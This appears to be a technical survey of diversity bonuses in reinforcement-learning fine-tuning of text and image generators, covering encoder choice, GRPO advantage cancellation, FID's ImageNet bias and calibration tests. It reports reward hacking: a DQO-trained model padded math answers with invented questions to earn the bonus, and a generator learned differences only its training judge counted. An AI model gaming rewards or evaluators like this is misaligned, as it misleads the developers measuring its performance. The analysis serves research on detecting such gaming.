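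The judge's weights stayed frozen in both cases, so changing its criteria can delay the problem without retraining. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the criteria, because one method grades stories separately and the other compares them in pairs. Neither this experiment nor COPO, which kept its labeller fixed, measures what retraining the judge would add. The claim that fresh labels make a leverage bonus safe therefore rests mainly on theory.

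### Diversity from uncertainty about the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues use uncertainty in a different way. Their method, ROSA, needs no measure of distance between outputs. It draws reward functions R from a distribution, generates n outputs, and maximises

the average over R of the highest R(yᵢ) among the n outputs.

Suppose half of readers want a sonnet, half want free verse, and each counts only their preferred form as a success. With n = 2, a model that always writes sonnets scores 0.5, while one that chooses the form at random scores 0.75. If 70% of readers want sonnets, the best policy writes them 70% of the time with n = 2 and about 60% of the time with n = 3.

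One criticism of diversity bonuses is that they can reward variety among failures. Suppose A and B are correct answers, C is wrong, and the distance between any two different answers is 1. One policy always gives A, and another gives A or C with equal probability. If the reward is quality multiplied by the average distance to other outputs, the first policy earns 0 and the second earns 0.25. If the bonus is instead added with weight β, they earn 1 and 0.5 + 0.5β, so the second policy scores higher once β exceeds 1. ROSA, with one reward function for A and one for B, gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0.375 when n = 2. ROSA doesn't need a distance measure, but it does need a suitable distribution of reward functions.

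In one experiment, two reward functions were exact opposites. Their average was always zero, so neither ordinary training nor training with a multiplicative bonus learned anything, but ROSA learned to satisfy both functions. In another, eight judges graded answers to math problems, but only six, three or one of them, depending on the setup, had the right target. ROSA handled the errors better than ordinary training, and better than pessimistic methods that used the lowest of the eight rewards or subtracted their standard deviation from the mean. On new problems from AIME 2025, it also did better on a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. That measure suits a method that spreads its answers across the judges' targets, but a user who sees only one answer benefits less.

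A developer could also apply ROSA to the uncertainty in a reward model's scalar head, by drawing many plausible weight vectors w with covariance S. GX-Chen and colleagues don't test this version, but its effect follows from the formula. For two outputs with the same expected score μ, the expected value of the better one is

μ + 0.40·√(ΔφᵀSΔφ).

ROSA thus becomes a distance bonus in the reward model's own embedding. The bonus is largest for differences whose effect on the score remains uncertain given the preference data. Unlike an additive bonus, it is almost zero for an output that is clearly worse. If the second output's expected score is lower by three times the square-root term, the gain is about a thousandth of what it would be if the expected scores were equal. But the effect of a difference can be uncertain because tastes vary or because the reward model lacks data, and the formula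 treats both the same way.

### Errors in outputs that look familiar

Bonuses, penalties and this version of ROSA all miss differences that the embedding doesn't capture. Suppose a fifth essay on the carbon tax, E, repeats essay A's argument but supports it with an invented statistic. If feature collapse removes the statistic from the embedding, E gets the same score and the same leverage as A. If A is familiar, E then receives neither a novelty bonus nor an uncertainty penalty.

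Outputs that merely lie close together have similar uncertainties. Writing u(y) for the leverage of y,

|√u(y) − √u(y′)| ≤ ‖φ(y) − φ(y′)‖/√λ.

Leverage divides by the covariance of the comparison outputs, which can enlarge a small difference in a direction where those outputs hardly vary. It may therefore detect differences that cosine distance would miss.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee accounts for such errors only through an added constant, which they drop because it is the same for every response. The actual error varies between responses and could be zero for A and large for E. They argue that pretrained embeddings are rich enough that most of the error lies in w, and their measurements support this for the errors that arose during their PPO runs. An error hidden by the encoder would have increased the gap between the two reward models without increasing U.

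Fresh labels don't fully solve the problem either. An optimistic bonus doesn't steer the generator toward E, and if the generator produces E by chance and people reject it, refitting w lowers A's score as much as E's.

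## What does an independent feature space add?

An independent encoder can pick up differences that the reward model's embedding discards, such as the different arguments in essays A and B. Experiments with text and images show that a diversity bonus from a separate encoder can increase variety with little or no loss of quality. But these experiments compare the bonus only with no bonus, or with the same bonus from another separate encoder. They don't include a bonus computed in the reward model's own embedding, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from independence.

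### General-purpose text encoders

DQO, a training method from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, measures the diversity of a group as log det(K + I). The embeddings come from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose sentence encoder. A Skywork reward model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scores quality, so the two networks have different pretraining, objectives and weights.

Each response's bonus is how much the log-determinant would fall without it. In a group of four identical responses, each gets log(5/4), or about 0.22. If the four embeddings are perpendicular, each response gets log 2, or about 0.69.

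The researchers trained small language models on four tasks and compared DQO with training on the quality score alone. The table shows two of the tasks, Dolly (a collection of general instructions) and GSM8K. Phrase variety is the number of different four-word sequences in ten responses, divided by the total number of four-word sequences. For Dolly, the best of ten is the highest reward-model score, and for GSM8K it is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer.

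| Encoder used for the bonus | Dolly, phrase variety | Dolly, best of ten | GSM8K, phrase variety | GSM8K, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.64 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.69 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 91.2% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.72 | 8.57 | 0.39 | 90.9% |
| gte-small | 0.68 | 8.50 | not tested | not tested |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | not tested | not tested | 0.39 | 90.4% |

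With the MiniLM encoder, the quality of a single response hardly changed. The average score on Dolly rose from 5.65 to 5.92, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 76.3%.

None of the measures used to evaluate DQO's diversity reuses the training encoder. Most count repeated words and phrases, so they can't distinguish a new idea from a new wording of the same idea. The researchers therefore also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge diversity, and it rated DQO's responses as more varied. In a small check with 18 prompts, human ratings favoured DQO on 17 and were tied on one.

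Changing the encoder made little difference, but all the encoders in the table are general-purpose models of sentence meaning. The comparison therefore shows only that DQO doesn't depend on one particular model of this kind. Results could differ with a very different embedding, such as the Skywork model's own or the style encoder with which Su and colleagues' measures failed to capture topic.

Two methods that use no encoder each did about as well as DQO on one task, but only DQO, of the three, did well on both. A method that favours unlikely responses reached a phrase variety of 0.70 and a best-of-ten score of 8.50 on Dolly, but solved only 80.4% of GSM8K problems within ten attempts. A method that keeps the model's choice of next token less predictable solved 92.6% of those problems, but its best-of-ten score on Dolly was only 7.70.

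The separate encoder added little time to training. On the reasoning task, a training step took 36.2 seconds with DQO and 36.8 without it. On creative writing, a step took 22.5 seconds with DQO and 21.0 without it.

### DINOv3 and DreamSim for images

He et al. train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GARDO, which measures how different images are using DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder. For each image in a group of 24, GARDO finds the cosine distance d to the nearest other image. It multiplies the image's advantage by d if the advantage is positive and leaves negative advantages unchanged. GARDO also applies a KL penalty to the images whose rewards look least trustworthy, about a tenth of each batch, so the most useful comparison for isolating the effect of the diversity term is between GARDO with and without it.

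On a task that checks the number, colour and position of objects, the diversity term raised the diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95 and left the task score at 0.95. On a text-rendering task, diversity rose from 19.89 to 21.60 and accuracy from 0.91 to 0.92. Scores from HPSv3, a preference model not used in this training, also rose on both tasks, so the higher diversity scores probably didn't come from worse images. But the diversity score is a mean pairwise distance in DINOv3, the encoder also used in training, and no results from a second encoder confirm the gain.

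Multiplying by d also shrinks most positive advantages, because cosine distances between images of the same prompt are usually well below 1. For an image with a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.2, an advantage of 1.5 falls to 0.3, while an advantage of −1.5 is unchanged. This weakens the push towards high-scoring images, which could slow the loss of variety even if d carried no information about how different the images are. A run that multiplied every positive advantage by the same average factor would test this explanation.

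Liu, Huang and colleagues use DreamSim, a similarity model fine-tuned on human judgments, in DiverseGRPO. The method clusters the N images for a caption and gives each image a bonus of √(N/n), where n is the size of its cluster. With 12 images, an image in a cluster of three gets 2.0 and an image in a cluster of nine gets about 1.15. The method adds 0.7 times this bonus to the quality score. In one run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the generator trained with the bonus kept producing such views.

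Compared with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, DiverseGRPO increased DreamSim diversity by 18.8% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore, and by 13.9% for both FLUX trained on PickScore and Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on HPSv3. Quality scores stayed level or rose slightly.

These gains are measured with the same distance that training rewarded. Liu, Huang and colleagues also report three measures that don't use DreamSim, and all of them improved. In the first of these settings, FID, which compares the overall distributions of two sets of images, fell from 56.2 to 43.1 (lower is better). But all three measures compare the trained generator's images with the original generator's, so they favour staying close to the original.

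DiverseGRPO has a second component that does this directly by penalising departures from the original generator in the early steps of image generation, which set the overall layout. The baseline has no such penalty. The penalty alone increased diversity, and adding the bonus increased it further, so the 13.9% to 18.8% gains come from both components, not from the DreamSim bonus alone.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more informative evaluation of a DreamSim bonus. Its method, DRIFT, sets each image's bonus to its mean squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. DRIFT caps the bonus, standardises it separately from the quality reward, and adds the two resulting advantages.

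DRIFT trains on DreamSim, so it also reports CLIP distance, the Vendi score and recall, which estimates how much of the original generator's range the trained generator still covers. The table shows its results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore. The DRIFT row appears to use the bonus without DRIFT's other components, because its gains over GRPO match those the paper lists for the bonus alone.

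| Generator | DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Recall | Vendi score | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.748 | 0.268 | 1.000 | 79.0 | 0.265 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.111 | 0.199 | 36.9 | 0.593 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.110 | 0.295 | 43.7 | 0.550 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.126 | 0.267 | 42.1 | 0.618 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.124 | 0.274 | 41.4 | 0.653 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.143 | 0.297 | 44.9 | 0.919 |

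DRIFT improved all four measures of variety over plain GRPO, so its gains weren't limited to the training encoder. The size of the gain depends heavily on the measure, though. Compared with GRPO with a KL penalty, DRIFT's DreamSim distance was 37% higher, but its Vendi score was only 3% higher and its recall 1% higher. DRIFT still had the better overall result because its reward was also much higher.

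The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. With HPSv2 as the reward, DRIFT had a higher DreamSim distance than DiverseGRPO (0.574 vs. 0.489) but a lower Vendi score (45.9 vs. 48.7). That comparison used 40 prompts. In a test with 100 prompts, DRIFT led on both measures.

DreamSim isn't fully independent of every scorer in these experiments. It combines features from CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP) and DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3. HPSv2 belongs to the same family as HPS-v2.1, which is a fine-tuned CLIP. A DreamSim bonus with an HPSv2 reward could therefore miss some of the same differences between images that the scorer misses, although the DINO features may capture others. Because DreamSim uses CLIP features, CLIP distance is also only a partly independent check on it.

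### What the quality score leaves out

In *DRA-GRPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether differences in reward reflect differences in content. They sampled several answers to each of many math problems. For every pair of answers to the same problem, they calculated the gap in reward and the cosine distance between the answers' embeddings from a separate text encoder. They measured the rank correlation between the two for each problem, and for more than 80% of problems it wasn't statistically significant.

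In one example, two correct solutions scored 2.782 and 2.855. One reads like someone thinking aloud and correcting mistakes, while the other defines its notation early and checks the calculation at the end.

This is evidence that the encoder's distances contain information missing from the reward, but not that this information is missing from a reward model's embedding. The rewards here came from fixed rules about correctness, length and format, so there was no reward model to compare with. Even if there had been one, responses with the same score could have different embeddings. A test of what a second encoder adds would compare the encoder's distances with distances in the reward model's embedding, not with the reward model's scores.

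Sample size may also partly explain the missing correlation. If the analysis used six answers per problem, as training appears to have done, each problem provided only 15 pairs, and a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level. It is also unclear from the example what the encoder measures, because the two solutions differ conspicuously in presentation but might use similar mathematics.

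DRA-GRPO uses the separate encoder to adjust the reward for repetition:

adjusted reward = Rᵢ / (sum of sᵢⱼ over the whole group, including the answer itself).

If all six answers in a group have identical embeddings, each keeps a sixth of its reward. An answer whose embedding is perpendicular to the others keeps all of its reward. An answer with a reward of zero stays at zero, however unusual it is.

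The researchers evaluated the method by its accuracy on five math benchmarks, which doesn't depend on any encoder. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adjustment raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 56.7% with GRPO, and from 56.0% to 58.2% with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Replacing the Jina encoder with one from Nomic gave 56.3% with GRPO and 57.6% with Dr. GRPO. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points.

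These improvements are small. About 70% of the gain over ordinary GRPO comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, or two more correct answers on 30 problems. The results suggest that discouraging repetition can help a little, but the paper doesn't measure whether the trained models use more distinct methods.

### Exploiting an independent measure

A separate encoder doesn't stop a model from earning the bonus with useless variation. A model trained with DQO earned it by padding its math answers when the reward checked only the final result. In an example from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, the model correctly answered a question about gold and silver coins, then started on a multiple-choice question about powers of five. When the bonus was tied to similarity with the prompt, the model answered a question about Bobby's lunch breaks, then invented one about Bobby's dog.

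The encoder correctly measured responses with different additions as different, so a more sensitive encoder wouldn't remove the problem and could even reward the additions more precisely. Scoring the whole response with a reward model removed the problem.

Even then, the weight of the bonus matters. The researchers replaced I with 0.1·I in DQO's formula, so that near-copies lowered the log-determinant more. Phrase variety on Dolly rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. The reward model still scored each full response, but the stronger diversity term outweighed that score.

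Image generators have a similar problem, because noisy or off-target images can be very far from the others in a group. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore cap DRIFT's bonus. They also prove that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof doesn't seem to account for the finished image. Over a whole generation, the bonus adds up to a multiple of that image's diversity, so an unusual image with a slightly lower quality score can still earn a higher total reward.

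*Forty Shades of Blue* combines a quality threshold with explicit penalties. The reward for a response is

λq·(quality reward) + λd·g·d + length penalty + language penalty + format penalty,

where λq and λd are weights, d is the nearest-neighbour distance, and the gate g is 1 for a response that reaches the threshold and 0 for any other.

The three penalties, each zero or negative, apply to excessive length, answers in the wrong language, and formatting faults such as stray labels that mark a new speaker's turn. A length penalty could discourage additions like those of DQO's model even if the quality check ignored them. But each penalty covers a trick the developers already know about. A bulleted version of essay A would probably avoid all three and still earn the bonus.

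A gate can still leave bad responses in the comparison. Suppose a group contains one good response and three nonsensical ones. If the bonus is the average distance from the rest of the group, the good response earns a large bonus merely because the others are bad. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite example answers, avoids this by measuring diversity only among rewrites that still do the task, and it sets the bonus to zero when there are fewer than two.

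### How GRPO can cancel the bonus

Even if the encoder captures the right differences, a diversity bonus can also fail because of how GRPO calculates advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group's average reward removes part of the bonus. Two outputs both earn a bonus for the distance between them, so an unusual output also raises the rewards of the outputs it competes with.

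In the group with three copies of essay A and one of essay B, using a bonus weight of 0.6 and the encoder that records only the argument, B earns a bonus of 0.6. Its presence also gives each copy of A a bonus of 0.2, so B adds 1.2 to the group's total. GRPO in effect compares B's bonus with the average of the other three, so B's lead is only 0.4, a third of what it contributed.

For a bonus based on mean pairwise distance and a group of K outputs, the fraction that survives is

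(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)).

This is a third for groups of four and three-sevenths for groups of eight, and it never reaches a half. With two outputs, it is zero, because both receive the same bonus and subtracting their average removes it, whichever encoder measured the distance.

Increasing the weight of an additive bonus can make up for the loss in groups larger than two. The required factor is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. This doesn't work in general when the reward multiplies quality by distance. With two outputs and a reward of q(1 + λd), the first output's advantage is

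½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd).

Two equally good answers get an advantage of zero whether they are different or identical. If one answer is slightly worse, a greater distance increases the penalty on it. DGRPO, the baseline in Albalak and colleagues' experiments, also multiplies quality by distance, so some of its poor results may come from how GRPO handles the bonus rather than from the encoder.

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. They compared it with GRPO on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. Both methods used a 9-billion-parameter model and a reward that multiplies quality by diversity. GRPO's outputs ended up with little variety in every run, while Team-GRPO's stayed diverse. Team-GRPO also scored higher on a measure that combines the quality and variety of a set of answers, by 1.16 with groups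 of two and 0.56 with groups of eight. The advantage persisted when a separate language model judged the answers.

The reward was the same in both cases, so the measure of difference can't have caused the collapse. Someone who saw only the GRPO runs could easily have concluded that the encoder caused it.

The cancellation affects the image and text methods to different degrees. DRIFT standardises its bonus separately, which restores the bonus's scale in groups larger than two. DQO computes each response's own contribution to the determinant, so it keeps the full signal unless a later step subtracts the group average again. GARDO multiplies advantages after GRPO has subtracted the average. If every image in a group has the same quality score, all the advantages are zero, so GARDO gives no reward for variety, however far apart the images are in DINOv3's feature space.

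## What do several encoders add, and do they fail together?

A developer can combine several encoders in the training bonus, so that each captures differences the others miss, or keep one encoder out of training and use it to check the results. Both uses depend on the encoders making different mistakes. If they all miss the same difference, the combined bonus won't reward it and the held-out encoder won't detect its loss.

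### Combining encoders in the bonus

Suppose k encoders each give a distance for the same pair of outputs. A developer could combine the distances with one of three simple rules:

- **Mean:** take the average of the k distances.
- **Minimum:** take the smallest.
- **Agreement:** count the outputs as different only if more than half of the encoders place them further apart than a set threshold.

In the carbon tax example, essay B differs from A in its argument, and essay C differs from A in its format. Let F be an essay that differs from A in both. As before, an argument encoder gives a distance of 1 if two essays make different arguments and 0 otherwise. A format encoder does the same for formats.

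| Rule | Encoders | A and B (argument) | A and C (format) | A and F (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Two argument, one format | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Mean | One argument, two format | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Minimum | Either set | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement | Two argument, one format | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement | One argument, two format | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum is the hardest rule to exploit, because a change that affects only one encoder gets no bonus. But the bonus is also zero if even one encoder misses a change, so B's new argument gets no bonus unless the format changes too. The mean is zero only if every encoder gives a distance of zero, but it rewards changes that only one encoder detects. The agreement rule depends on which encoders the developer includes, so replacing one argument encoder with a second format encoder turns a bonus for new arguments into a bonus for new formats.

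If every embedding has length one, averaging the cosine distances from several encoders is equivalent to joining their embeddings end to end and using the result as one larger embedding. The mean therefore works with the determinant and the Vendi score as well as with pairwise distances. The minimum distance doesn't always work with the determinant or the Vendi score. Suppose one encoder gives outputs 1 and 2 the same embedding, another gives outputs 2 and 3 the same embedding, and all other pairs are perpendicular in both. The similarity matrix under the minimum rule then has a determinant of −1, which can't be a squared volume.

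The distances also need a common scale. If one encoder's distances run from 0 to 0.1 and another's from 0 to 0.8, the minimum will nearly always come from the first. Replacing each distance with its percentile among the same encoder's distances for a fixed set of pairs would solve this.

How much the mean helps depends on how strongly the encoders' errors are correlated. If each encoder's error has standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has standard deviation

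σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Three encoders with independent errors reduce the error to 0.58σ. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, three encoders reduce it only to 0.93σ, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.89σ. No published work seems to compare these rules in a diversity bonus, so the argument for each relies on this kind of reasoning.

### How closely text encoders agree

In *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), three widely used text encoders gave very similar results. The paper mainly searches for system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that draw varied responses from a language model without retraining it. To compare ways of measuring variety, the researchers collected 58,090 responses from three language models, using four datasets and five sampling methods. They measured a response's novelty as its cosine distance from the nearest of ten ordinary responses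 by the same model, and diversity as the mean pairwise distance within a set of ten responses. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, also scored both from 1 to 5.

The encoders were BGE-M3, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and all-mpnet-base-v2. The table shows rank correlations for novelty across single responses and for diversity across sets of responses to the same prompt.

| Comparison | Novelty | Diversity |
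|---|---|---|
| One encoder with another | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| An encoder with the language-model judge | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.53 |

All three encoders tracked the judge about equally well, so the choice among them hardly mattered. For the same reason, adding a second or third encoder of this kind to a bonus would provide little new information.

The encoders also agreed with one another much more than with the judge. Noise in single scores could explain part of this gap, but a gap remained when the researchers averaged the scores for each combination of model, dataset and method. The encoders' average diversity scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.98 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.67 with the judge's. Each measure's averages were also very stable when the researchers recalculated them on random halves of the prompts.

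The judge may be the one that is wrong, since five language models scoring the same outputs agreed only weakly on diversity (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.65 for novelty. Gemini agreed least with the other four on diversity. Chen, He and colleagues point out that agreement among judges shows consistency, not correctness, and the same applies to encoders.

In the study, BGE-M3's embedding distance followed wording at least as closely as it followed the judge's scores, which gives some indication of what the encoders have in common. Its novelty scores correlated at 0.79 with the judge's and at 0.80 with a measure based only on phrases shared with the reference responses. For diversity, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.65.

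The novelty correlation with the judge fell from 0.79 to 0.38 when the comparison was limited to responses from one method to one prompt. The lower figure is more relevant to a training bonus because GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt.

### Strategy and phrasing in mathematics

Correct solutions to the same math problem share a topic and an answer, so comparing them tests whether an encoder can detect a difference in method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

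Seventeen annotators labelled 80 pairs of solutions, with two people judging each pair. The two agreed on 64 pairs, and the researchers chose the labels for the rest. A GPT-5.2 judge matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs and differed on only two of the 64 that the annotators had agreed on. The researchers then used this judge to sort many more solutions by approach.

They tested each diversity measure on pairs of sets, with four correct solutions to the same problem in each set. The measure had to give a higher score to the set with more approaches. The table shows how many problems were available for solutions written by Qwen3-8B-Base, one of the three language models. Each problem supplied 500 comparisons.

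| Tier | Approaches in the two sets | Problems | Solution pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 178 | 0 and 4 of 6 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 112 | 4 and 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 58 | 5 and 6 of 6 |

Mean pairwise cosine distance, computed with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, did well in Tier 1 but much worse in Tiers 2 and 3. It showed the same decline with four other encoders (BGE-M3, an OpenAI embedding model, and two code encoders). BGE-M3 had agreed closely with two other encoders on novelty, but it still didn't measure mathematical strategy reliably.

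The last column suggests that part of the decline comes from the test. Moving from one approach to two changes four of the six pairs, while each later step changes only one. Suppose pairs with different approaches are, on average, one standard deviation further apart than pairs with the same approach. If the pairs' distances were independent, ranking by mean distance would get about 88% of Tier 1 comparisons right but only 61% in the other two tiers. The decline therefore shows that the encoders' signal about strategy is weak, but it doesn't show that they have none.

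A paraphrase test by Lee and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by replacing y = mx + b with mx − y + b = 0. These small changes put solutions with the same approach further apart than the original solutions with different approaches. A generator trained on such a distance could earn a larger bonus by rewording one method than by finding another.

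Material that most solutions share, such as restated conditions and answer formatting, also hides differences in strategy. Correct solutions typically shared 61% of their words, and cosine distance separated approaches less well on problems where they shared more. In a direct comparison of single pairs, cosine distance did worse than a count of shared two-word sequences on solutions from at least two of the three models.

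The weakness also matters in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with ordinary GRPO and with DQO's embedding bonus, then estimated how many different approaches would appear among 16 correct solutions. The estimate was 2.30 before training. Averaged over three training runs, it fell to 1.71 with GRPO and 1.69 with DQO. The embedding bonus therefore preserved no more approaches than training without it, even though DQO had increased other measures of variety in its creators' experiments.

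Choosing an encoder with a very different purpose would reduce the overlap in errors but could introduce new ones. The style encoder in Su and colleagues' benchmark missed differences in topic, so its results would differ from a semantic encoder's without showing that the semantic encoder was wrong.

Even encoders of meaning gave different results in that benchmark. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, mean pairwise distance only weakly tracked the number of topics in a set and how evenly the sentences were spread across them. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it tracked both reasonably well. With e5-mistral-7b-instruct, it tracked evenness well but the number of topics poorly. Establishing which encoder measures the intended difference requires examples whose differences are known, because neither agreement nor disagreement between encoders can establish it.

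### Shared training and the Fréchet Inception Distance

Encoders can make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data or labels. The clearest example comes from image generation, where the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) was for years the main score for comparing generators. FID uses Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the classes of a large labelled collection called ImageNet. It takes 2,048 features from just before the network's class scores and compares their means and covariances in real and generated images:

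FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance for the real images, μ₂ and Σ₂ are those for the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that FID could improve greatly without the images getting better. ImageNet has no class for people, so in portraits FID responded most to objects outside the face, such as seat belts and bow ties. The researchers generated 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2, an image generator, and gave each one a sampling weight. They adjusted the weights to minimise FID, then used them to draw 50,000 portraits. The generator didn't change, and the portraits with large weights looked no better than those with small ones.

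They then calculated the same kind of distance with features from other networks. The table shows how much each distance fell, for portraits and across all five image collections they tested.

| Features | How the network learned them | Portraits | All five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet labels | 66% | 42% to 72% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 37% | 17% to 42% |
| SwAV | Images without class labels | 13% | 6% to 17% |
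| CLIP | Images with captions | 4% | 4% to 11% |

The selection used only Inception features, but the ResNet-50 distance also fell sharply. ResNet-50 is a different network trained on the same labels, so it shared much of Inception's error. SwAV and CLIP shared less of it. The same percentage change may not mean the same improvement in each of the four feature spaces, but low sensitivity alone doesn't explain CLIP's small change. In another comparison, the CLIP distance differed by about 40% where the images were visibly better.

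The same problem affected a real comparison of generators. Projected FastGAN is trained using EfficientNet, another network trained on ImageNet. On portraits, it achieved about the same FID as StyleGAN2 but produced more distorted faces. The CLIP distance clearly favoured StyleGAN2, in line with human assessments. EfficientNet and Inception have different designs and weights, but the fact that both were trained on ImageNet was apparently enough to make FID unreliable as a check.

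Evaluators now have more choice. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, list Inception, CLIP and DINOv2 as standard sources of features for Fréchet distances. To measure diversity, they use DINOv2 with the Vendi score and with the Rényi kernel entropy score, which is

1 / (average of sᵢⱼ² over all i and j).

Both scores were higher for real images than for generated ones on every dataset tested. But because both use DINOv2, neither can detect a difference that DINOv2 misses. DINOv2 would also be only a partly independent check on GARDO, whose training bonus uses DINOv3, a later model from the same family.

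It is less clear how often reward models with common pretraining make the same mistakes. In the experiments by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, disagreement among three reward models was a weaker sign of error than the last-layer uncertainty of a single larger one. Shared mistakes could explain this, since models that are wrong in the same way don't disagree. But the three models were less than half the size of the larger one, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. A direct test would compare the errors of reward models that share pretraining with those of models that don't.

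### Checking with a measure kept out of training

Training can make even an accurate measure less trustworthy. After finding that embedding distances missed mathematical strategies, Lee and colleagues tried rewarding a variety of strategies directly. During training, the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B grouped each problem's correct solutions by approach, and each solution in a group of size n earned a bonus of 1/√n. A smoothed version, √(3/(n + 2)), falls more slowly as the group grows. The GPT-5.2 judge took no part in training.

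The table shows how many approaches each judge found, on average, among 16 correct solutions.

| Generator | Training judge (Qwen) | Held-out judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| GRPO with 1/√n bonus | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| GRPO with smoothed bonus | 1.79 | 1.50 |

With the 1/√n bonus, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to the held-out judge. The smoothed bonus shows the problem more clearly, because it preserved more approaches than ordinary GRPO by the training judge's count but fewer by the held-out judge's. The generator had apparently learned to produce differences that only the training judge counted.

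These judges are language models, not encoders, and the experiment used only one generator size. But the same risk applies to a distance bonus.

One held-out judge may not be enough to rank similar methods. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the evaluator, it also counted fewer approaches in every trained model than in the untrained one. But a bonus for using different equations preserved the most approaches of any training method according to GPT-5.2, and the fewest according to Claude.

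Some evaluations reuse an encoder that helped choose the training data. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) trains a model on varied solutions to math problems, after using embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a family of text encoders, to help remove outliers. It then uses Sentence-BERT to measure the trained model's diversity. With 50 samples per problem on GSM8K, the mean distance between correct solutions rose from 0.106 to 0.152. A measure of distinct word sequences also rose, from 0.309 to 0.448, so the gain wasn't limited to Sentence-BERT's distances. But this second measure reflects phrasing, so it can't show whether the model found more ways to solve the problems.

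### Calibration on sets of known diversity

Keeping an encoder out of training prevents the generator from exploiting it directly, but doesn't ensure that the encoder measures the right kind of difference. A developer can check this beforehand by testing the encoder on sets whose diversity is known.

In *Beyond Controllability*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied whether speech generators produce a variety of voices when given the same general description. Before measuring any generated speech, they tested 11 encoders that recognise speakers. They built 100 sets of 240 recordings for each of 14 speaker counts, ranging from 6 to 240 known speakers, and calculated the Vendi score of every set.

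With all 11 encoders, the average score rose with every increase in the number of speakers, so each encoder would have passed a test of ranking alone. But three encoders' scores were too compressed to use. Their averages rose by a factor of at most 1.35 between 6 and 240 speakers, and the increase from one speaker count to the next was nearly always smaller than the random variation between sets. The other eight encoders' averages rose by factors of 2.7 to 6.7, and for each, at least 12 of the 13 increases exceeded that variation.

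Lin and colleagues kept those eight encoders, and all eight rated the output of each of seven speech generators as less diverse than real recordings of the same texts. Their agreement is more convincing than agreement among untested encoders, because each had already proved able to distinguish sets with few speakers from sets with many.

The test also provides weak evidence that encoders with similar pretraining may fail together. The three rejected encoders included the only two built on speech models pretrained without speaker labels. However, the third had been trained from scratch, and two cases are too few to attribute their failure to the pretraining.

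An encoder could score well in calibration partly by responding to recording conditions, since recordings of one speaker often share a microphone and a room. Even the most responsive encoder's score grew by a factor of less than 7 when the number of speakers grew by a factor of 40, so the scores can be used to rank sets but not to count the voices in them.

For text, a developer would need two kinds of calibration set. In one, the number of arguments or strategies increases while the wording stays as similar as possible, and the diversity score should rise. In the other, the wording changes while the arguments stay the same, and the score should hardly move. For mathematics, the solutions and paraphrases from Lee and colleagues come close to providing both. A developer could run this test on a reward model's own embedding before any training, with far fewer resources than a full experiment.

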